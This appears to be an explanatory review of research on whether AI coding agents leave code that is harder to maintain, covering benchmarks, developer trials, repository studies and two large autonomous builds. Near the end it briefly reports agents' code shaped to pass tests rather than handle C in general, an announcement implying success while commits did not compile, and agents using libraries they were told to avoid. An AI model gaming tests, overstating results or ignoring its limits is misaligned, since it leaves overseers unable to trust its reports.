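1. The researchers take the project's code from before the fix, delete the bodies of some functions and keep their names and parameters.
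2. An agent writes the missing code from a detailed description.
3. The researchers keep the result only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the fix.
4. The agent then attempts the benchmark's task twice, once with its own functions in place and once with the developers' functions.

Four benchmarks provided 1,377 suitable tasks, covering ten programming languages. Many tasks dropped out at the third stage, and the main comparison uses the 406 that remained for all four models. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent started from its own functions.

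| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is a single task, as is Claude's gain on FeatBench. The larger benchmarks are more informative. On SWE-Bench Pro, GLM solved 34 fewer tasks when starting from its own code, while GPT-5 solved 187 of the 406 tasks from either starting point. The average difference across all four models is −5.5 points.

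How much harder agent-written code makes later work therefore seems to depend on the model. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an observational study of pull requests in real projects, similarly found that several measures of quality and maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people.

Patel and colleagues found that the loss also varied by type of task, averaging 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring.

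#### Input checks and error handling

Patel and colleagues then examined 405 pairs of attempts in which one succeeded and the other failed. In 64.7% of the pairs, the successful attempt was the one that started from human code. They tested which differences between the agent's functions and the developers' functions predicted this result.

| Difference in the first-step code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
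| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity, which penalises nesting | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If only the human-code attempt succeeds in 60 of 100 such pairs, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying these odds by 1.83 gives about 2.7, which corresponds to 73 pairs in 100.

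A short example shows why complexity measures can miss this kind of difference. A developer might write the first of these functions and an agent the second:

```
def get_order(order_id):
    return orders[order_id]

def get_order(order_id):
    return orders.get(order_id)
```

If the order doesn't exist, the developer's function raises an error and the agent's returns an empty value. Both functions are the same length and have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and any test that looks up an existing order will pass with either.

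The next task might be to build a page that shows "Order not found" when `get_order()` raises an error. The agent's function doesn't raise one, so the page tries to display an order that doesn't exist.

Returning an empty value is reasonable in itself, but it causes trouble here because the new page relies on an error, which the developer's version had always raised. The later tests come from the project's own developers, so the comparison probably favours code that follows their conventions, including unwritten ones.

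In one case, an agent added a `disabled` property to a menu option in a TypeScript program, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. In a later task, the agent gave a new option the same property. All nine follow-up tests failed because the dialog never appeared.

These differences explain only some of the failures. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which the later change succeeded only when built on the human's code, and the agent's first version differed from the human's in more than style. The difference was still fully present after the later change in 85.9% of cases, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 20.6%. The 20.6% also includes other kinds of differences, such as changed return values.

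A language model also labeled which functions had changed input checks or error handling. A person agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they reviewed, and a second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. The association therefore looks fairly reliable, but most of the failures remain unexplained.

### When the agent's code already fails

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, consists of 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They did not require the agent's first change to pass.

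The agent did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. It started every task in a fresh session and never saw the tests used for scoring. Before using a sequence of tasks, the researchers replayed the developers' changes to confirm that the earlier tests still passed, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete.

Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. It grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps.

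The loss was much larger when Pan and colleagues also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass. Agents met this standard in 33.6% of runs that started from the developers' code and 19.6% of runs that started from their own, a loss of 14.0 percentage points. Of the 1,996 pairs, agents succeeded only from the developers' code in 346 and only from their own in 66.

To find out where the loss came from, the researchers split the pairs by whether the agent's code already failed an earlier test when the new task began:

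| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

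Two-thirds of the agents' repositories already failed earlier tests, and these account for the whole loss. Part of the 21.9 points comes from how success is measured, because an agent that starts with a failing test must repair it to succeed, even though nobody has told it about the failure. But agents in this group also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often, so inherited failures hindered new work too.

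In one example, Pan and colleagues asked an agent to extend a library that reads patches, which are files listing changes to code. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from text. The agent split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The second task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

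The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how often agents fail, and even the best combination solved only 53% of the first tasks. A stronger model would probably leave fewer failures behind. A harness that runs the earlier tests after every change and returns the failures to the agent would probably do the same, but the agents in this study did not have one. If the agent could not repair its change, a gate could at least keep that change out of the code the next task starts from.

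### Why the two studies disagree

The two average losses are similar in size but measure different things. CodeThread's 5.5-point loss was measured only on agent code that passed its first tests. Under roughly the same condition, Pan and colleagues found a difference of +2.7 points, with an interval that rules out a loss of more than half a point for the tasks they tested.

| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
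| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's first task | Rewrite existing functions | Make a small change to working code |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50, in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
| Size of the developers' changes | 3.3 files on average for the later fix | Median of one file and 17 lines |
| First attempts that fail their tests | Excluded | Included, then analysed separately |
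| Steps | Two | Three |

The number of steps can't explain the disagreement. Code debt should build up as an agent makes more changes, so we would expect more of it in the longer sequences.

Differences between the models may explain part of it. GPT-5 showed no overall loss in CodeThread, and Pan and colleagues used newer models that may write code closer to the developers' own. But no model appears in both studies, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks.

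Project size probably matters more. CodeThread's largest loss came from SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks involve larger changes to professional codebases. An agent can read most of the code that depends on a function in a 1,744-line program, but in a larger one it may never see the code that relies on a particular error.

The most important difference may be in the first task and its tests. A function that has been in use for years often handles odd cases that nobody wrote down or tested. CodeThread agents had to recreate such functions and could lose some of that behaviour while passing every test. SWE-Maintain agents usually left the old functions in place and added a few lines. Also, 55 of the 200 later tasks were functionally unrelated to the earlier ones, so code debt had less opportunity to show.

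Each study also selected its cases in a way that could affect the result:

- Patel and colleagues excluded code that already passed the tests for the later fix. This probably removed some cases in which the agent had written better code than the developers.
- Pan and colleagues found no loss only in the third of cases where the agent had already done well. These tasks were easier, since agents solved 54.3% of them from the developers' code compared with 23.7% of the others. The result may not apply to harder work.

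Individual SWE-Maintain cases also showed code debt. One task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had removed a function called `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that used `xrange` at the time. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next one. When later code from the project used `xrange` again, eight of ten tests failed.

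Some of this disagreement is about how to distinguish code debt from an inherited failure. The agent's version of `get_order()` would have failed at once if someone had tested it with an unknown order number. Without that test, the same code passes and looks harder to build on. Much of what looks like code debt may therefore be faults that no test has exposed yet.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams can protect later work by keeping the earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Their data support the advice about tests, but three small changes are too few to rule out the slow structural decline seen in SlopCodeBench. The CodeThread results suggest that teams can also take the precaution of testing how an old function handles missing, empty and invalid input before an agent rewrites it.

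### Longer sequences

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), previously called EvoClaw, is a benchmark in which agents work through 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. Each milestone combines related commits into one piece of functionality, and each project has 9 to 23 milestones. Agents must submit a milestone's prerequisites before starting it.

The researchers scored each milestone on two measures:

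recall = required new tests that the agent made pass ÷ all required new tests

precision = (tests made to pass + 1) ÷ (tests made to pass + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone has 20 new tests, and the agent makes 16 of them pass but breaks 34 old ones. Recall is 0.80, precision is 17 ÷ 51 = 0.33, and the score is 0.47. If the agent had broken nothing, the score would have been 0.89.

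Agents scored above 80% when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. No model completed more than 13.4% of the milestones without failing a test. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate as the projects progressed. Precision soon stopped improving, because agents broke old behaviour faster than they repaired it. This looks more like a build-up of inherited failures than of code debt, because we would expect new features to slow down too if the code had become much harder to extend.

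The starting code wasn't the only difference between the runs, though, because agents in the continuous runs also carried over summaries of a long working session. The score can also exaggerate the damage. A milestone has about 17 new tests on average and 6,218 old ones, so one fault that stops the program from starting could make thousands of old tests fail at once.

Running tests seemed to help up to a point. Agents that tested their work moderately often scored highest, while those that repeatedly edited the same files without running the tests did worst. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that an agent needs to learn about a failure before it builds on it.

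### When people do the later work

All of these experiments used agents for the later task, so they are weak evidence of how hard the code is for people to work with. An agent can search hundreds of files in minutes, but it starts each new session with no memory of the project. A person reads more slowly but may remember why the code looks the way it does.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers find it harder to extend someone else's AI-assisted code. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to extend one of those solutions without AI. Of the 151 people who completed a task, 95% were professional developers and 75 took part in the second phase.

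| Second-phase result | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from code written without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. With 75 participants, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also imprecise because nearly half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked.

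Borg and colleagues passed on only solutions that met the acceptance tests, so their trial examines the effect of code debt rather than inherited failures. It gives fairly good evidence that AI-generated code doesn't make later work much harder for people, at least for small tasks.

One possible warning sign was that people who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of solutions, compared with 31% in the other group. But they also removed this kind of problem more often, in 20% of solutions compared with 9%.

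The trial took place mainly in late 2024, and the most common assistants were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Nobody handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent, so a developer had steered the work and presumably understood most of the result. That may not be true of code that agents write today. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so if difficult code made people give up, their experience is missing from the results.

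#### Extending code that an agent wrote for you

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is a newer trial that is closer to present use but tests something different. Fifty-four computer science students built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe, each randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. They then answered questions about their own code while seeing at most short extracts of it. Finally, all had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

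The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions about their code. Their advantage largely disappeared in the final task, even though they started it with more complete programs, which made the new features easier to add. When Balepur and colleagues statistically adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse than the other group at extending it.

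That adjustment weakens the evidence, because it no longer compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. A student who built a good first version with only the chatbot was probably a strong programmer, and the background quiz may not have fully measured that skill. The result for understanding is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the adjustment. Even so, the students worked on one small program, and the agent used GPT-4.1, an old model.

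In this trial, the difficulty comes from what the author failed to learn, so it could arise even if the code is excellent. The trial by Borg and colleagues could not detect it, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. A company could face this difficulty when an agent is unavailable, or when an engineer has to explain a fault in a program that an agent wrote for them.

Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically understood less of their code. Students understood more when the agent had written simpler code. This is another correlation, but it suggests that limits on complexity could help people even where they make no difference to the next agent.

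## What has happened to code quality in projects that use agents?

In open-source projects that adopted AI coding tools in 2024 and 2025, code complexity rose to roughly 35% to 43% above the level expected from similar projects. Static analysis warnings rose too, probably largely because the projects had more code. But studies that track files and lines after merging mostly find that people change agent code no sooner than human code, and their results differ on whether it needs more bug fixes. Surveys report frequent production failures but can't show what caused them.

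### How repository data can mislead

Public repositories record every change, so researchers can follow hundreds of real projects for months, far longer than most experiments last. But the teams chose for themselves whether to use agents. A team may adopt an agent just as it starts a large new feature, which would have made the code more complex even without the agent.

It is also hard to tell which code an AI wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for its bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. Other AI-written commits carry no trace, so researchers count them as human. If 30% of the files in a "human" group came from an AI, a true difference of 10 percentage points between AI and human code would be measured as 7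 points.

Finally, more code brings more warnings even if its quality stays the same. A project with 10,000 lines and 200 warnings that grows to 15,000 lines at the same standard will have 300 warnings, or 50% more. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents and found that some agents introduced more issues than others. Most of these differences disappeared when the number of issues was divided by the amount of code changed.

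### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. It compared these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and a similar history of activity.

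Like Chen and Stratton, they used a difference-in-differences model. It estimates how each project would have developed without Cursor. Suppose a project had 1,000 warnings before adopting Cursor and 1,430 six months later. If the trend in other projects suggests it would have reached 1,100 anyway, the estimated effect is 1,430 ÷ 1,100 = 1.3, or 30% more warnings.

The statistical model accounts for lasting differences between projects, such as how careful the team is, but not for other changes that coincide with adoption. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which is reassuring but can't rule out such changes.

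The gain in speed was large but temporary. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. After the second month, neither measure was significantly higher. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months studied, by an average of 30% and 42% respectively.

Complexity here means cognitive complexity, which penalises nested code, summed over the whole codebase, so it tends to grow with the project. A second model estimated how growth in one month affected quality and speed in the next. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. The first model also controlled for lines of code, so the two give different estimates of how much of the increase is due to project size. The 9% is the safer estimate of how much complexity Cursor added beyond ordinary growth.

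The second model also suggests that complexity slows later work. According to its coefficients, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) But complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so rising complexity can't explain why that gain faded in two months. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects did keep some of the extra speed in months when developers were still editing the configuration files.

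### A replication with later agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. It dated adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request, usually in mid-2025. It analysed 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use separately from 117 that had already used an AI editor.

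| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits per month | (+2.6%) | +36.3% | (+3.1%) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | (−6.3%) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | (+19.0%) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.0%) | (+7.9%) | (−0.9%) |

The changes in brackets are not statistically significant.

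In projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity was 21% higher than expected in the month of adoption and about 49% higher five months later. Unlike the Cursor projects, these projects also kept adding code faster than expected.

By the sixth month, projects that already used an AI editor were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected, yet their complexity remained high. Greater output can't easily explain the high complexity. It was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so the earlier tools, or something else about these projects, may be responsible.

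#### Do instruction files limit the damage?

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the same projects by whether they had committed instruction files or other configuration for AI tools. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% without them and 14% with them.

The evidence that a short instruction file halves the damage to code quality is weak. The researchers checked for the files in November 2025, so some teams may have added them long after adopting agents. Projects with files were also more popular and more active, and may have had stricter review or better models. The gap could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that a difference in complexity this large would appear about one time in five if the files had no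 effect. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

### What happens to agent code after merging

Figures for a whole project can't show which code caused a change in quality. Some researchers instead track how often anyone has to modify the code that agents wrote.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects over the same period, and followed each file for at least six months.

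| | Agent files | Human files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Commits per file | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Commits that fixed bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Commits that added features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Commits made by people | 83.2% | 93.0% |

Agent files averaged 0.36 bug fixes each, compared with 0.56 for human files. The gap in commits was largest in the first month, when agent files received about half as many as human files, and had narrowed by the fourth month.

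These results favour agent code, but the files may have had different purposes. Developers may keep agents away from the most important code, which gets the most use and so the most bug reports. They may also avoid editing agent code because they don't understand it. Sawada and colleagues warn that a file with few changes isn't necessarily a good one.

#### How the choice of method changes the answer

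*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such results depend on method. The study followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways.

The comparison between human and agent code depends partly on whether it counts third-party code that developers copy into a project, because a single update can replace all of that code. In this sample, 34% of the human lines were in folders for copied or automatically generated code, compared with under 4% of the agent lines. Including those folders raised the share of human lines that later changed from 30% to 50%, which makes agent code look far more durable than it is.

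Their earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), excludes these folders from its main result, compares code only within the same project and gives each pull request equal weight. Lines from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, had a hazard ratio of 0.76, so at any given time after merging, an unchanged line was about 24% less likely to change than one written by a human. For Devin, which works more independently, the ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference from human code.

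Across the 88 analyses, the result for Copilot and similar agents was mostly in the same direction, but the result for Devin varied. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. But lines in the same project aren't independent, because one commit can rewrite thousands of them. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

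They also used language models to classify why people changed the code. After they corrected for the models' mistakes, about 24% of the changes fixed a defect, whether the original code came from supervised agents, Devin or people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. It found that agent pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain such a change.

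Other researchers found that agent code needed more repair. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. Xia and Miller found that agent lines lasted about as long as human ones but received more bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, they also found no significant difference in how long lines lasted, but the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the changes.

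#### Faults that remain

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared static analysis results before and after 302,579 commits labelled as AI-written. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Most issues were code smells, such as unused variables, and the commits removed slightly more of these than they added. But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

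Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still present in the latest version of the code. They did not measure human commits in the same way, so we can't tell whether people would have left fewer.

### More code, weaker review or worse code?

Rising complexity is the most consistent result. It appears in the Cursor study and in both groups of the replication, and it fits the structural decline in SlopCodeBench, where agents extended their own programs. The rise in warnings is less informative because codebase growth may account for most of it. Neither adoption study found a clear change in duplication.

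Complexity can rise without a matching rise in bug fixes because a long, deeply nested function can still work. The harm may appear only when someone has to change it, and six months may be too short to see that. The studies of merged code are also limited by their reliance on pull requests. Sawada and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests, as did Agarwal and colleagues for the replication. Khosravani and Mockus found that a census based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects where commits show that Claude Code was used.

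Weaker review could also explain part of the rise. Repositories mostly contain code that someone has accepted. If a maintainer used to send back every overcomplicated function and now approves half of them, the codebase will get worse even if the drafts are no worse than before. At least a quarter of the Cursor projects had at most one contributor, so there was probably nobody else to review the code. Review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied became slower and produced more comments, so it didn't weaken everywhere. The adoption studies didn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed each change, so they can't separate the effect of weaker review from that of worse generated code.

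A planned study could separate them better. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues' *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods and hypotheses in advance, so it has no results yet despite its title. The researchers will take resolved issues from a dataset of 450 established projects, restore the code from before each fix, and have agents using three different models solve the same issue. They will then compare the agents' versions with the developer's on measures such as complexity and duplication.

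This removes the problem of projects choosing when to adopt agents, and no reviewer will filter the agents' code. The developers' fixes all date from before 2021, so AI agents can't have written them, but the models may have seen them in training. The study will estimate long-term debt by adding up the differences from separate fixes, which can't show what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier design.

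### Production failures

None of these measures shows how often agent code causes failures for users. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a LeadDev article, reports a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. 81% said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage "linked to its use of AI-coding tools" in the previous six months. The quoted wording is from the article's paraphrase of the survey question.

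Other companies that sell software for finding faults report similar figures. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* describes a March 2026 survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. IT Brief UK reports a figure of 82% from a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. But all three sponsors benefit if customers worry about AI-written code.

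The 81% figure is also weak evidence about the quality of the code. Suppose one release in 100 causes an incident, whether AI or people wrote the code. A company that makes 200 releases containing AI-written code in six months then has an 87% chance of at least one incident. To show whether AI code fails more often, a survey would have to compare the number of incidents per release for AI-written and human-written code.

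"Linked to" is also much weaker than "caused by". Suppose the web shop goes down after a release that contains an agent's new page and an engineer's change to the database settings. A manager may remember the agent's page, even if the settings caused the outage. Readers can't check the manager's survey answer as they could check a published incident analysis, which would normally identify the faulty change, explain how it led to the failure and report whether reversing it solved the problem.

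Liu and colleagues describe a bug that the agent Devin introduced in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites. Devin changed a function so that it passed on a value called `cache`, but nothing in the function defined that name, so the program raised an error whenever it reached that line. The bug stayed in the code for 42 days until a maintainer removed the argument. Liu and colleagues don't report that it caused an outage. Pylint, the linter they used for Python, can detect undefined names without running the program. If the project had required code to pass that check before merging, the agent would have had to fix the mistake first.

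## What happens when agents build large systems with little human direction?

Agents can build large programs that do much of what people wanted if someone supplies a precise goal and a good way to check the output. In early 2026, agents wrote a C compiler that could build Linux and, in a separate project, a browser engine that could display Wikipedia. Nobody approved individual changes, but people still redirected both projects, mostly by rewriting the tests or the instructions.

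People can direct a project by choosing the goal, supplying the specification and tests, correcting the design during the work, and reading the code. A project that its builders call autonomous may lack only the last two. Suppose the web shop's owner asks for a refund system, gives the agents the accountant's rules and 200 past refunds with the right amounts, then leaves them alone for a week and never reads the code. The owner has still given the agents a great deal of direction through the request, the rules and the past refunds.

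### Two projects from early 2026

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Carlini published in February, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler in Rust. Each agent ran in a loop much like Huntley's Ralph. Nobody assigned the tasks. An agent claimed one by writing a small file to a shared folder, then did the work and merged it.

Cursor used far more agents to build its browser engine, FastRender. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents with equal status had avoided hard tasks and spent most of their time waiting for each other. Cursor therefore split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, gives further details.

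| | Anthropic's C compiler | Cursor's browser engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak |
| Running time | Two weeks | About a week for the longest run, three weeks in all |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | "Trillions of tokens", with no price given |
| Code | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| What worked | Building Linux, SQLite and Redis; 99% of tests in most compiler test suites | Displaying Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub pages |
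| What did not | Its own assembler and linker were unreliable, and its output ran slowly | JavaScript was switched off, and pages had visible faults |
| Human changes along the way | New tests, a comparison with another compiler, continuous integration | New harness designs, and new instructions between runs |

### How the compiler's agents knew what was correct

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback, because an agent with a faulty check will solve the wrong problem. C compilers already have large test suites, so each agent could pick a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

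Working in parallel broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those randomly selected files.

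Suppose the selection has 64 files and the new compiler miscompiles one. The harness compiles half of them with GCC instead. If the kernel now works, the bad file is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. The harness can find the file in six rounds of halving. Agents with different selections could then fix different bugs at the same time.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules for merging. He also tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. For example, the code for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors must fit in 32 kB, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kB, so it uses GCC for that stage instead.

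Carlini also specified some of the design in advance, and he assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise and improve the structure. He was correcting the design through these agents rather than by editing the code himself.

#### Outside inspections of the compiler

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it a competent textbook implementation but found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at handling C in general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

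John Regehr, whose research group develops tools that test compilers with random programs, checked this. Regehr (2026) cites an early report in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, meaning that it produced versions that behaved wrongly, without any warning. One bug was that the compiler could treat `-8u` as −8. In C, `-8u` normally means 4,294,967,288, because the `u` makes the number unsigned.

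Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to Codex, with no guidance beyond the reference compilers. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no further miscompilation.

Lattner was right that the original tests had missed basic faults. A compiler built only to satisfy its tests might have needed a new design, but this one needed 11 fixes. Regehr says that nobody could have taken this for granted. The result covers only the parts of C that the two tools generate, and it doesn't measure how easy the compiler is to maintain. Regehr did not try to understand the fixes.

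### The browser that did not compile

The agents building the browser had copies of the published web standards in the repository. They also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, and the Rust compiler rejected invalid code. A standard is less helpful than a reference program in one respect, because it doesn't show which parts matter most. Agents instructed to implement the standards spent time on features that few websites use.

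Two days after Cursor announced the project, a programmer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor soon repaired the build and added instructions. Willison (2026) then ran the browser and reported, in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that pages were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign appeared beside Google's search button.

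The broken commits were partly deliberate. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor first required every commit to be correct. With hundreds of agents at work, a single typing error could stop them all, and many would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor dropped the requirement and let agents commit small errors for others to repair. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, but gives no figures. He suggests keeping a separate branch where an agent regularly repairs a snapshot for release, which would have spared embedding-shapes the 34 errors.

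This trade-off makes sense for errors that the compiler will report to the next agent. It would be much riskier for a wrong delivery fee, which later checks might miss.

#### Changes between runs

Once a run had started, people could only stop it. But "a week without intervention" describes one run rather than the whole project. Between runs, Cursor looked at what had gone wrong and changed the harness or the instructions:

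| Problem | Change | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents used existing libraries in a browser meant to be written from scratch | Instructions that named forbidden libraries | Agents stopped using them |
| Agents neglected speed | Explicit speed requirements and enforced time limits | Agents balanced speed against other goals |
| Some code leaked memory or stopped responding | Tools to limit and manage running processes | The system could recover |
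| Hundreds of agents waited for one large program to compile | A restructuring into many separate packages | Work went several times faster |

The restructuring left the code badly broken, but the agents got it working again within a few days. The most serious problem was the first version's architecture, which could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the original specification, which the agents had followed. No check tested whether the design could later support JavaScript.

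### A browser with one person steering

embedding-shapes then built a basic browser to make a point about Cursor's. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took one person, one Codex agent and three days. The program has 20,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of FastRender's total. It displayed Willison's blog almost correctly, with one image missing, and he found the code fairly readable.

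This comparison comes closest to testing the effect of human direction on the same task, but it is not a fair test. The small browser relies on the operating system to handle text and images and does not support JavaScript, while FastRender's agents were writing a JavaScript engine. Lin also wanted to study how agents coordinate and did not intend FastRender for general use. The comparison still suggests that most of FastRender's code was unnecessary for displaying simple pages, so lines of code are a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

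### Large systems from later in 2026

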